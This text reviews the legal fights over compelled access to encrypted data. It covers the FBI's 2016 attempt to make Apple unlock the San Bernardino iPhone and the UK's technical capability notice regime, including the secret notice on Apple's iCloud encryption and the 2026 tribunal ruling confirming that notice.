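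Prosecutors said the software would be useless on any phone but Farook's, because it would contain that phone's identifier. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, said they misunderstood how the company releases software. Apple writes one operating system for all phones of a given model and personalizes the signature when someone installs it. Once the tool existed, he said, Apple could adapt it to another iPhone 5c in minutes, and so could an attacker with enough access to Apple's systems.

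Both descriptions can be true. The identifier would stop a thief from using a stolen copy of the finished software on another phone, so long as Apple's signing process remained secure. But a second court could still order Apple to change the identifier and sign the software again. That would take minutes, so Apple could no longer argue that complying required weeks of engineering. Prosecutors said Apple could destroy the software after use, but then it would have to do all the work again for the next order.

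Apple had some precedent for asking the court to consider harm that compliance might cause later. In *Plum Creek*, a 1979 case, the Ninth Circuit refused to order a sawmill owner to let employees wear monitoring equipment for a government safety investigation, partly because the equipment might cause accidents. Prosecutors replied that nobody at Apple faced physical danger, and that the sawmill investigators could have done their work without the equipment.

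Apple also relied on the Supreme Court's 1977 remark that using pen registers was "by no means offensive" to the telephone company, which used them itself to detect fraud. Apple had never built such software for its own use and found the idea deeply offensive. Prosecutors said that programming in general could not offend a company that did it for a living. That misses the Court's point, which was about the particular help requested. But Apple's reading is also a problem, because it would give a company some power to avoid an order by objecting strongly enough.

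Google, Microsoft, Facebook, AT&T and Lavabit filed briefs supporting Apple, according to *Apple v. FBI*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that also supported the company. Police and prosecutors' associations supported the FBI, as did families of people killed in the attack.

### Did the FBI need Apple?

The Department of Justice told Pym that Apple and FBI technicians had considered four other ways to get the data and agreed that none would work. Telephone records gave too little information. Nobody had paired the phone with a computer that might hold a copy. The existing iCloud backups were too old. The phone could not make a fresh backup automatically because the county had changed the iCloud password remotely in the hours after the attack.

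The county had changed the iCloud password on the FBI's instructions. According to Apple, the Justice Department first blamed the county for the change, then admitted the FBI's role, and finally defended the decision as reasoned. FBI Director James Comey had meanwhile told Congress that the change was a mistake.

Apple also argued that the FBI had not tried hard enough to find help inside the government. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, said that every expert he knew believed the National Security Agency could open the phone. According to Apple, prosecutors claimed they had no duty to ask other agencies. San Bernardino's police chief also said there was a "reasonably good chance" that the phone held nothing useful.

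### Had Congress already said no?

Courts cannot use the All Writs Act to get around a statute that specifically covers the question. Apple said CALEA, the 1994 law on telephone wiretaps that Lavabit had also cited in its appeal, was such a statute.

Apple cited three limits in CALEA. The law does not authorize law enforcement agencies to require "any specific design" of equipment or services. It exempts "information services," which include electronic messaging. Even a telephone company does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. Apple argued that it was implausible that Congress had excused telephone companies from this work but left courts free to impose it on companies that the law exempts altogether.

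Prosecutors argued that CALEA covers communications in transit, while the messages on Farook's phone were already stored there. They read the clause on design as limiting only CALEA, because it states that "this subchapter" does not authorize agencies to dictate a design. Pym had acted as a judge under a different statute. They added that Apple might be a messaging provider when it ran iMessage, but it was a software developer when it wrote the phone's operating system.

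The government's reading of CALEA's clause about design fits the words better, but Apple's argument from the law as a whole is harder to dismiss. In a hearing on the bill, a senator asked FBI Director Louis Freeh whether it would hold back encryption. Freeh answered that companies would only have to hand over the bits as they had them, and that if the bits were encrypted, "that is my problem." He was describing wiretaps, but it would be strange if Congress had left that problem with the FBI while the much older All Writs Act allowed a judge to pass it to Apple.

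The two sides also disagreed about what to infer from Congress's inaction. Officials had drafted an extension of CALEA and then dropped it. *The Washington Post* obtained an August 2015 email in which Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, wrote that the hostile mood in Congress "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack." Apple inferred that the government was asking a court for a power it could not get from lawmakers. The Department of Justice replied that a bill can fail for many reasons, including a belief that existing law is sufficient. The Supreme Court has repeatedly warned against reading much into bills that did not pass, so the email did more political than legal damage.

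### Is writing software a form of speech?

Apple also argued that the order would violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts had held that computer code can count as speech. Apple said that engineers choose among many ways to write a program and that this program would express a view the company rejected. Apple would also have to sign the software, which it regarded as endorsing code it considered dangerous.

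The government answered that it did not care what the code expressed, and that Apple could write whatever it liked as long as the phone accepted unlimited passcode guesses. Prosecutors compared the order to a law, upheld by the Supreme Court in 2006, that made universities admit military recruiters if they wanted federal money. Apple found the comparison far-fetched and said the same logic would let the government force an artist to paint a poster.

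Apple's First Amendment argument was weaker than its argument on the statute. A court can accept that code is speech and still treat an order to make a machine work as mainly a rule about conduct. Apple's signature on the software would also have been an odd sort of endorsement, since it was meant for one phone in FBI custody. Apple separately argued that the government was conscripting its engineers in violation of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which was a more natural objection to an order to create software. Prosecutors replied that nobody has a constitutional right not to develop source code.

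### Judge Orenstein's answer in New York

On February 29, while Apple and the government were still exchanging briefs in California, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein ruled for Apple in a New York case. Prosecutors had applied the previous October for an order requiring Apple to help search another iPhone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*.

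That phone ran an older operating system, and Apple could extract data from it without building anything new. The company had obeyed many such orders before. Orenstein himself questioned whether he had the authority to issue the order, and Apple then objected. Apple later acknowledged that no judge had previously questioned whether the All Writs Act allowed these orders.

Orenstein held that the Act fills gaps in the law but does not give courts every power that Congress has not forbidden. If it did, he reasoned, judges would be doing lawmakers' work. He also rejected the prosecutors' claim that Apple was merely worried about its public image.

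The Department of Justice asked a district judge to review Orenstein's decision, and told Pym that it was wrong and did not bind her. The department complained that Orenstein had overlooked the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Mountain Bell* and a 1966 Supreme Court decision on congressional inaction. Overlooking *Mountain Bell* is less serious than it sounds, because Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind judges in New York.

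If Orenstein was right, the San Bernardino order was almost certainly unlawful, since Pym had demanded much more from Apple. If he was wrong, the order could still have been unlawful, because a court could decide that the Act covers help with an old phone that Apple already had a method for unlocking, and still refuse to make the company invent a method.

### The outside vendor

Pym had scheduled a hearing for March 22. The day before, prosecutors told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone, and the hearing did not take place. On March 28 they reported that the FBI had the data and no longer needed Apple.

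Some people suspected that the FBI had known of another way to open the phone all along. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, was worried enough that the matter reached the Justice Department's inspector general. The resulting report, *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), cleared the FBI of lying, finding no evidence that it could open the phone when Comey testified or when prosecutors first went to court. It also found that the FBI had not pursued every possibility before saying it needed Apple.

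The Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, the part of the FBI's technology division that mainly handled devices in criminal cases, led the search for a way to unlock the phone. The Remote Operations Unit, in the same division, worked mostly on national security. Its chief said that nobody had asked for his help, and that he had long understood that a "line in the sand" barred the use of his unit's classified tools in criminal cases.

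He began contacting vendors only after a managers' meeting on February 11, five days before prosecutors applied to Pym. He already knew that one vendor had finished nearly 90 percent of a method for that type of phone but had put the work aside. The vendor made it a priority at his request, came forward on March 16, and demonstrated the method to FBI leaders four days later.

The cryptographic unit's chief had relied on a senior engineer who said he had checked with "everybody." Nobody kept a record of whom he had asked, and the unit had not asked its partners to check with outside vendors. The unit's questions also emphasized that prosecutors might use the evidence in a criminal trial, which may have discouraged people from mentioning classified methods.

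When the vendor succeeded, this chief was unhappy that the case against Apple could not continue. He asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Hess had feared that the chief knew of a way to unlock the phone and kept quiet to win a ruling against Apple. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had hidden an existing method, but concluded that the chief may not have been interested in researching every possible method.

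The FBI disputed part of this account. It told the inspector general that the vendor had developed the technique on its own and that there had been no delay. The inspector general preferred the testimony of the Remote Operations chief, which two other managers supported.

These findings badly weaken the claim that the FBI needed Apple. Prosecutors had told Pym that the government knew of no other method, and as far as they knew this was true. But they were asking her to force a company to write software, based on a search that had missed a nearly finished alternative. If the Remote Operations chief had called his vendor in December, there might have been no case.

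### What the case left undecided

On March 29, Pym canceled her original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot, meaning that nothing remained for her to decide (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). The New York case ended similarly in April, when prosecutors withdrew their request because someone had given them the passcode.

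The San Bernardino case ended without a ruling on any of Apple's objections, unlike the Lavabit appeal, which produced a ruling on procedure. Pym never decided whether the All Writs Act allows an order to create software, whether CALEA prevents one, or whether a court must consider the danger to other customers when it measures the burden. Orenstein's opinion remains useful to a company in Apple's position, but other judges are free to disagree with it.

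No later appeals court decision or act of Congress appears to have settled the question, and Lee and colleagues still treated it as open in 2026.

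## What is a UK technical capability notice?

A technical capability notice is a secret order to make sure a company will be able to help when investigators later bring a warrant. The Secretary of State, in practice usually the Home Secretary, can give one under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. That section was written for this purpose, whereas the prosecutors who wanted Apple's help in San Bernardino relied on a statute from 1789. Regulations from 2018 list what a notice may require, and a 2025 code of practice guides the officials who use the power.

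### A notice obtains no data

A technical capability notice is meant to ensure that a company already has the means to carry out a warrant when one arrives, and can do so "securely and quickly," according to the *Notices regime code of practice* (2025). The notice does not itself entitle anyone to read a message. Investigators still need a warrant to intercept communications or hack a device, and an authorization to obtain records of who contacted whom.

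*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* set out what a notice can require. A company may have to hand over intercepted messages within one working day of receiving a warrant, and send them as near to real time as is reasonably practicable. It may have to be able to intercept the messages of one in every 10,000 of a service's UK users at once, or 3,000 people for an app with 30 million UK users. It may also have to "provide, modify, test, develop or maintain" the systems needed to do this.

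A notice is therefore an order to preserve access, and to create it if the company cannot yet do what the notice requires. Apple argued in 2016 that American law gave courts no power to make it build a new tool. The British regulations grant that power explicitly, so a company that receives a notice has to argue about the limits of the power instead.

According to the code, an obligation to remove encryption likewise "does not require the operator to remove encryption per se," but it may require the operator to keep the ability to do so when served with a warrant.

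This is legally correct but gives customers limited comfort, because the company has to build the capability into its product before anyone knows whose data investigators will want. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a British group that opposes the power, argues in its *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* that a notice "grants access to the data of all users." That overstates the legal position, since investigators still need a warrant. FIPR's argument about security is stronger. Once a provider's staff can decrypt customers' data, criminals can blackmail those staff and any government can send them an order.

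Under the code, a notice can require security vetting for those staff, along with audits and regular independent testing of the systems they use. These precautions should make blackmail and theft harder, but they would not stop an order from another government.

### Who can receive one

The minister can give a notice to a postal operator, a telecommunications operator, or a company that plans to become either. The Act defines "telecommunications operator" to include anyone who offers people in the UK a service for creating, managing or storing communications sent over a network. The code's examples include web-based email, messaging apps and cloud services. An online marketplace may count insofar as it lets users message each other, and a hotel may count if it gives guests internet access. Officials kept the definitions broad to cover new technologies, which leaves room for argument about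 whether AI developers count.

The 2018 regulations exempt companies that serve no more than 10,000 people from the duties on interception and hacking, but not from those on communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and how). Lavabit was a small business but had far too many customers to qualify. According to the code, notices are likely to go only to companies that regularly receive warrants or similar demands.

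A notice can also go to a foreign company and require it to act outside the UK. Parliament widened this reach in the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*. The definition of an operator now includes a company that runs a system entirely abroad, if another company uses that system to serve people in Britain. The minister can also give one operator a notice so that a different operator will be able to help. These changes make it harder for a multinational to argue that the subsidiary serving British customers does not control the servers and that the parent company controlling them has no British customers.

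### Consultation and approval

Before giving a notice, the minister must formally consult the company, including on the design of the capability. The code expects informal talks to start long before this, with officials and intelligence agency staff explaining what they may require. A company therefore usually knows roughly what a notice will require before receiving it, unlike Apple in 2016, which got its order on the day prosecutors asked for it.

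Section 255 of the Act lists what the minister must take into account:

- the likely benefits of the notice;
- the number of users of the service, if known;
- whether compliance is technically feasible;
- the likely cost;
- any other effect on the company.

If the notice would require the company to remove encryption, the minister must specifically consider the feasibility and cost of doing so. The minister must also consider whether less intrusive means would work, and the public interest in both privacy and "the integrity and security of telecommunication systems."

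That last consideration covers the danger to a company's other customers, which no judge ruled on in the San Bernardino case. In Britain, the minister must consider this danger but may decide that the benefits to investigators outweigh it.

A company can also argue that less intrusive means are available. FIPR points out that the same Act already lets investigators hack the devices of particular suspects, as they did in Operation Venetic against users of EncroChat encrypted phones. Hacking leaves everyone else's encryption intact, but it requires a flaw in the device, which investigators cannot count on finding.

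If the minister decides that the notice is necessary and proportionate, a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision before the notice can be given. Judicial Commissioners are serving or former senior judges who oversee surveillance powers. They apply the principles of judicial review, under which a judge normally asks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether it was the best one. They must also take enough care to meet the Act's general duties on privacy. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners, to decide. If the Investigatory Powers Commissioner also refuses, the minister cannot give the notice.

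This is a real check. The minister has at least heard the company's objections, while Judge Pym signed her order before hearing Apple's. But the Act gives the company no right to put its case to the commissioner unless it later asks for a review.

*Miscellaneous and general provisions*, the part of the Act that contains these powers, requires the government to contribute an appropriate amount toward a company's costs. This contribution "must never be nil," and the minister has to agree to it before work begins.

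### What does "electronic protection" cover?

Section 253(5)(c) of the Act allows a notice to impose "obligations relating to the removal by a relevant operator of electronic protection," provided the protection is "applied by or on behalf of that operator to any communications or data." The Act does not use the word "encryption" when it describes what a notice may require.

The 2018 regulations turn this into a duty with three alternatives. A company must be able to disclose communications "in an intelligible form where reasonably practicable," to remove protection applied by the company or on its behalf where reasonably practicable, or to let the person with the warrant remove that protection. The third alternative omits the words "where reasonably practicable," but according to the code, a notice can require a company to remove encryption only where it is reasonably practicable for that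 company to comply.

Some cases are easy. Apple encrypts the mail on its servers and holds the key, so a notice can require it to remain able to decrypt that mail. If a Gmail user encrypts a message with PGP before sending it, a notice cannot make Google remove that encryption, because Google did not apply it. If a company hires a contractor to encrypt its service, the contractor acts on the company's behalf, so the company is responsible for the encryption.

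The disputed case is end-to-end encryption that a provider builds into its own product. When Tom turns on Advanced Data Protection, Apple's software encrypts his photos, but the keys exist only on his devices. It is unclear whether Apple has "applied" that protection, and whether it can "remove" it without the keys.

A company could argue that the answer to both questions is no. Tom chose the setting, and his phone made the keys and encrypted the data. "Removal" also suggests encryption that the company is able to undo, and decrypting data without the key is not reasonably practicable for anybody. On this reading, the power can make a company keep the keys it has, but not collect keys it never had.

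The government could reply that Apple applied the encryption in any ordinary sense, because Apple designed it, wrote the code and delivered it to Tom's phone, while Tom only pressed a button. The duty also extends beyond what a company can do today, since the regulations refer to "provid[ing]" a capability as well as maintaining it, and to modifying and developing systems for the purpose. Apple could send out an update that uploads Tom's keys, which already happens when a user turns Advanced Data Protection off. The question would then be whether it is practicable for Apple to change its product, and it probably is.

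The government seems to have the better argument about who applied the encryption. A company that chooses the method, writes the software and controls the updates can't easily claim that someone else applied it. The company's argument about removal is stronger, because Parliament could have let ministers forbid encryption that a provider cannot open, but chose narrower wording. The outcome would also depend heavily on what "reasonably practicable" covers. If it covers only engineering, Apple would struggle to show that an update is impracticable. If it also covers damage to customers' security, or to a business that sells itself on privacy, Apple would have a much better case.

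Critics of the law mostly assume the wider reading. FIPR describes a notice as changing services in which only users hold the keys, and Privacy International treats notices as a threat to end-to-end encryption. But no published ruling appears to have settled whether they are right. Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals are challenging the lawfulness of the whole system, and Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* gives December 2026 as the date of the main hearing.

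Even on the narrow reading, a company that keeps any ability to decrypt data may be required to use it. According to the code, a company that removes encryption for its own business reasons may have to hand over readable data in response to an ordinary warrant, even if it has not received a technical capability notice.

### Secrecy and enforcement

Neither the company nor its employees may reveal that a notice exists or what it contains without the minister's permission. The code's justification is that criminals who learned of a capability might move to another provider. The code lists people the minister might allow a company to tell, including contractors who will build the system, other affected operators, and lawyers preparing for a court case. A company needs no permission to speak to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office. FIPR objects that an American company could not answer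 questions from the US Congress about a notice.

If a company disobeys a notice or reveals it, the minister can ask a civil court for an injunction. A company that then defied the court would risk penalties for contempt, much as Levison did. The 2024 Act made the duty of secrecy enforceable in this way too.

The UK can serve more kinds of technical capability notice on foreign companies than it can enforce against them. It can enforce notices that relate to interception or communications data, but not notices about hacking. This limit may protect a foreign cloud company less than it seems to, because interception law covers messages stored in a provider's system as well as messages in transit. A British injunction will matter much more to a company with offices and sales in Britain than to one with neither.

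A company that obeys a British notice may break another country's law. Under the code, the minister should take account of foreign law and work with the company on ways to avoid a conflict, and the company should raise the problem during consultation.

### Asking for a review

A company that objects to a notice can refer all or part of it back to the minister who gave it. The minister must then consult a Judicial Commissioner, who considers whether the notice is proportionate, and the Technical Advisory Board, an official panel that considers the technical demands and the cost to the company. Both must let the company give evidence. The same minister then decides whether to revoke, change or confirm the notice, but can change or confirm it only with the approval of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is a judge.

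The review used to have no fixed deadline. Regulations, the *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025), now allow 180 days, which the minister can extend only if the company and a Judicial Commissioner agree. Within that time, the minister normally has 30 days from receiving both reports to decide. A company can also take its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, as Apple reportedly did.

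The company does not have to comply with the disputed part of a notice during the review. But since the 2024 amendments, it must not change the service in any way that would have "a negative effect" on its ability to help with warrants. It can still install routine security patches, and it can remove encryption because that makes surveillance easier.

The restriction may block shutdowns as well as new encryption. Levison closed Lavabit rather than continue under an order he found intolerable. A British company that closed a service during a review could no longer help with warrants about it, so the wording of the ban seems to cover closure too. It is unclear whether a court would order an unwilling owner to keep a business running.

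### Advance warning of new products

The 2024 Act also created a separate notification notice, which requires a company to tell the minister a reasonable time before making certain changes to its services. The minister can give one to any operator that has helped with a warrant, authorization or notice under the Act, and does not need a Judicial Commissioner's approval. Notification notices are subject to the same secrecy as technical capability notices.

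The 2025 regulations limit the duty to changes that would materially affect the company's ability to help investigators. Closing a service can count, and so can a change in the company's ability to provide the content of messages, which seems to include adding end-to-end encryption. The code gives the example of a company that cuts how long it keeps certain data from six months to seven days. Bug fixes that leave the software's intended functions unchanged do not count, nor do changes by companies that serve no more than 10,000 people.

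According to the code, a company that receives a notification notice doesn't need the minister's consent to go ahead with its plans, and the minister can't use the notice to demand technical changes. But the advance warning gives the government time to use its other powers. Suppose a messaging company reports that it will introduce end-to-end encryption in the spring. Before the launch, the minister completes the consultation, gets a commissioner's approval and, on March 1, gives the company a technical capability notice. The company can ask for a review. During the review it doesn't have to build anything, but it can't launch the encryption, possibly until late August. If the minister confirms the notice, the company may never be able to launch the encryption in the form it planned.

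A company that already has a technical capability notice may have a similar duty, because the 2018 regulations allow the notice to require it to give warning of new services and proposed changes.

*The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1 and Transitional Provisions)* Regulations (2024) brought some of the 2024 amendments into force that October, and the rest could not take effect until after a consultation on the new code. All the changes in the table are now law.

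| Change | In force |
|---|---|
| Wider definition of an operator | October 14, 2024 |
| Notices expire after two years unless the minister renews them | October 14, 2024 |
| Advance warning of product changes | June 20, 2025 |
| No harmful changes during a review | By August 2026 at the latest |

To renew a notice, the minister must find again that it is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve the renewal. For notices that already existed, the same regulations started the two years on October 14, 2024, so those notices were due to expire in mid-October 2026 unless the minister first renewed them or added to their demands.

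### Australia's limit on weakening security

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 also created technical capability notices, but they cannot require a provider to build a "systemic weakness" into its product. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, excluding any that the provider introduces only into technology connected with a particular person.

The British Act contains no such prohibition. A British minister must weigh the security of a service's other users, but can lawfully decide that access matters more. However, Britain requires a judge to approve each notice, while Australia relies on two ministers.

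A company would probably prefer the Australian rule, because a prohibition is easier to enforce than a duty to consider something. Companies and governments could still disagree about what the rule prohibits. For example, the software the FBI wanted from Apple sounds like a weakness aimed at one person, but Apple could quickly have adapted it for other phones.

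## What happened after the UK served a notice on Apple?

In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had secretly ordered Apple to give British investigators a way into encrypted iCloud data. Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. For almost two years the government would not say whether the order existed. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice.

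The tribunal confirmed little else. Public knowledge of the notice's scope still comes from journalists' unnamed sources, American politicians, and legal papers that describe hypothetical facts.

### What Advanced Data Protection changes

Under Advanced Data Protection, Apple does not hold the keys to most iCloud data, but it still holds the keys to mail, contacts and calendars, according to the news summary *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

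| iCloud data | By default | With Advanced Data Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Health data, saved passwords | Apple cannot read it | Apple cannot read it |
| Device backups, iCloud Drive files, photos, notes | Apple can read it | Apple cannot read it |
| Mail, contacts, calendars | Apple can read it | Apple can read it |

Investigators would probably find backups the most useful of the data that the setting protects, because a default backup includes the key to the user's stored messages.

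Apple introduced the setting in December 2022, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). Until then, Apple held the keys to every customer's iCloud backup.

### The leak and the withdrawal

The *Post* published its story on February 7, 2025, and the tribunal's judgment in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025) later summarized it. According to the newspaper, whose sources included a former White House security adviser, the Home Secretary had served the notice in January and wanted a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material. The *Post* knew of no precedent for this in a major democracy. It predicted that Apple would stop offering encrypted storage in Britain rather than break its promises to users, but that this would not satisfy the demand, which also covered other countries.

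*The Times* of London followed up the story and added that "Home Office sources" had confirmed it. This attribution later became evidence against the government.

Apple gave no reason when it withdrew the feature. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that the law would forbid Apple from explaining if a notice were the cause.

American officials were under no such restriction. On February 25 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that she had learned of the matter from the press. She called any foreign demand for a backdoor into Americans' data an egregious violation of their privacy. Two days later President Trump met the British prime minister and told an interviewer afterwards, "We told them you can't do this." He said the order was like something one hears about with China.

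### The first ruling on secrecy

Apple challenged the notice at the tribunal, and the Home Secretary's lawyers asked the judges to keep the whole case secret. On March 5 they also asked the tribunal not to announce that a hearing was taking place. Singh and Johnson replied that holding a hearing in complete secrecy would be "a truly extraordinary step," and that the government had not justified it. The tribunal's website gave the date, the case number and the judges' names, but not the parties.

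Journalists had already reported Apple's challenge. The BBC and nine other media organizations wrote to the tribunal to argue for openness, as did five members of the US Congress. The lawmakers also wanted Apple to be free to discuss the notice with Congress, but the judges said they had no power to allow that.

On April 7, 2025, after a private hearing, judges Singh and Johnson ruled that the public could know the names of the parties and that Apple was suing over the power to issue notices. British courts usually have to accept a minister's view that a disclosure would harm national security, unless that view is irrational or legally flawed. The judges rejected the Home Secretary's view and gave their reasons in a separate judgment that only the parties could read. Their public ruling did not confirm that Apple had received a notice, and they warned readers not to treat it as a sign that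 the press reports were true.

Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals had filed their own challenge the day before the private hearing. The tribunal planned to hear much of both cases in public over seven days in early 2026, according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*. The judges would work from "assumed facts," a hypothetical account that lets a court rule on the law without the government admitting what it has done. The tribunal refused WhatsApp's request to join Apple's case.

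### American pressure and a narrower notice

The dispute with Washington moved faster than the lawsuit. On July 20, 2025, the *Financial Times* quoted an official in Britain's technology department who said that the US vice president was very annoyed and that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down." On August 19, Gabbard announced on X that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor. The Home Office still would not say whether it had made such a demand.

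Gabbard described the concession as protection for the data of American citizens, and said nothing about anyone else's.

According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a report ten days later covered a tribunal filing that described the order as applying to iCloud customers anywhere in the world. Computer Weekly added that the order covered everything users stored in iCloud, not only the data that Advanced Data Protection protects. The filing set out assumed facts, so it does not prove what the notice required. But it is consistent with the *Post*'s account, and the tribunal would have had little reason to spend seven days on a hypothetical that did not resemble the real dispute.

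On October 1 the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The order applied only to British citizens' data, according to Ars Technica's *UK once again demands backdoor to Apple’s encrypted cloud storage* (2025). A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, dates the second notice to July instead. No official has confirmed either date, or even that there were two notices. In *The Ticker Tape*, Keenan and Basri (2026), two law lecturers at University College London, infer that under American pressure the Home Office either withdrew the original notice and issued another or substantially changed it.

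If these reports are right, diplomacy freed American users from the notice within about seven months, before any court had considered whether the notice was lawful. The US also had legal grounds to object, because the two countries' data-sharing rules forbid each from intentionally targeting the other's citizens, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*. British users had no foreign government to object on their behalf. In the October report, two senior British figures said that the US administration was no longer pressing the UK to rescind the order.

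The tribunal dismissed Apple's original claim because of a "change of circumstances," which it did not describe publicly. If the government had withdrawn or replaced the notice, that would explain the dismissal. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, and Liberty (2026) announced on August 4 that the tribunal had notified it of the new case.

### Why "neither confirm nor deny" failed

The government's refusal to discuss the notice is a policy, not a law. As Keenan and Basri explain, the policy works only if officials apply it consistently. If they denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would confirm the true ones.

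Officials consistently declined in public to say whether there was a notice. Security Minister Dan Jarvis did so in Parliament, and the Home Office did so when a member of the public asked for information about it. That person complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates access to official information. The ICO's February 2026 decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, upheld the refusal under an exemption for security bodies.

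The tribunal heard arguments on September 17, 2026, in three parts. The first was public, the second excluded the campaign groups, and the third also excluded Apple. A barrister appointed to assist the tribunal argued for those excluded. The government's lawyer said that confirming the notice would materially assist hostile actors. Lawyers for the campaign groups called the refusal to confirm it "farcical."

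The tribunal's rules forbid it to disclose anything that would harm national security, so the judges had to decide whether disclosure would cause any harm, and could not weigh that harm against the public's interest in knowing. The government normally has a large advantage on that question, but a 2025 High Court ruling had reduced it. In that case, MI5 had given false evidence to a court. The High Court held that judges' respect for an official assessment depends on their confidence in how officials prepared it. It also held that a party relying on "neither confirm nor deny" must tell the court about anything that might be a departure from that policy.

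The Home Office's evidence was not very convincing. Its witness said that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" the notice. The Home Office had looked into the newspaper stories and said it had identified no government source, but it did not describe the investigation. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that it also offered no assessment that the disclosures the tribunal had allowed in April 2025 had done any damage. The Home Office had had 17 months to find out whether revealing Apple's lawsuit had helped terrorists or foreign spies.

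*UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found that officials had briefed the press with authorization from ministers, senior officials or special advisers. The judges had to infer this because no briefer had come forward. The inference was reasonable, since two newspapers had separately quoted government sources and the Home Office gave no details of an inquiry that might have supported a different conclusion.

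Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson disclosed the other departure from the policy in a letter, which the three judges quoted in their judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). According to the letter, Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but had expressly forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The judges saw this permission as another clear breach of the policy.

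They wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice, and that Google's chatbot would give the answer to anyone who asked, so hostile actors would learn almost nothing new from confirmation. They said the Home Secretary had not shown that revealing that she had, "as is the case," given Apple a notice would damage national security.

Keenan and Basri believe this is the first time a British court has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. Even in the cases that followed Snowden's leaks, the tribunal had worked from assumed facts and let ministers decide what to admit.

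The ruling may help other companies less than it seems to. Apple won because the story had leaked, officials had spread it further, and the government could not explain how. A company whose notice had not leaked would not have this evidence.

Some specialists would go further and publish more from the start. Andrew Dwyer, who lectures on information security at Royal Holloway, University of London, argued that an order that could remove encryption from millions of people is unlike a live operation and should not have the same secrecy. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote in 2018 that the details of any scheme for access to encrypted data would probably become public anyway. They also rejected the assumption, used in the official argument for secrecy, that criminals would simply switch services. Martin (2026) recalls both arguments in *UK court confirms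 British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

### What the judges have still to decide

The notice's contents remain secret. The judges accepted that publishing all of the material would damage national security, but they did not accept that every detail must stay hidden. After both sides have exchanged evidence, the judges will decide which details to release. They also issued two judgments that the public cannot read, one of which Apple cannot read either.

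Nobody has yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The tribunal had scheduled the campaign groups' case for December 2026, but everyone agreed that this had become impractical. The parties now expect a full hearing of both challenges in the first half of 2027.

Apple's challenge has five grounds, and the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public. One is whether a notice can require interception outside the UK. The answer would matter most for a worldwide notice, but it could also matter for a notice limited to British users if Apple keeps their data on servers abroad.

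The other question is whether ministers can use the power to regulate the security that companies offer their customers. The answer could settle much of the dispute over what counts as removing "electronic protection." If the tribunal agrees with Apple, ministers will find it hard to use a notice to keep a feature like Advanced Data Protection out of Britain. If it disagrees, Apple will have to rely more on its remaining arguments, including its claim that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires.

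The government can still avoid a decision by withdrawing the notice or settling the case, as the tribunal has acknowledged. The San Bernardino case ended in a similar way, when prosecutors no longer needed Apple's help. Otherwise, the timing makes a ruling more likely, because notices last two years unless the minister renews them, and one given in September 2025 would still be in force at the hearing.

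### "Maintain the ability" and "never built a backdoor"

The government said more after it lost. A spokesperson told Martin that Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies for several years, and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." The spokesperson compared the power to a judge's authority to let police search a criminal's home, parcel or car. Apple welcomed the tribunal's decision. In September 2025, it had written on its UK support page that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would.

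These statements contradict each other less than they appear to. Apple can already open the backups of customers who use the default settings, and does so when it receives a valid warrant, so "maintain" is accurate for those customers. Apple evidently does not regard this as a backdoor, since it openly keeps the keys to these backups and uses them to help people recover their data.

Apple cannot open the backup of someone who has turned on Advanced Data Protection. To gain access, it would have to obtain the keys again, probably by changing its software. Requiring Apple to do this would be an order to create access, in the terms used for the San Bernardino case.

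The government could answer that "maintain" refers to what Apple could do before December 2022. Until then, police with a warrant could get any British customer's backup. In 2025 the Home Office described notices as a way to keep "existing and long-standing" capabilities as technology changes, according to Computer Weekly. That fairly describes what investigators lost. But Apple had offered the feature for about two years before the reported date of the first notice, and customers who turned it on had good reason to expect that Apple would not later recover their keys.

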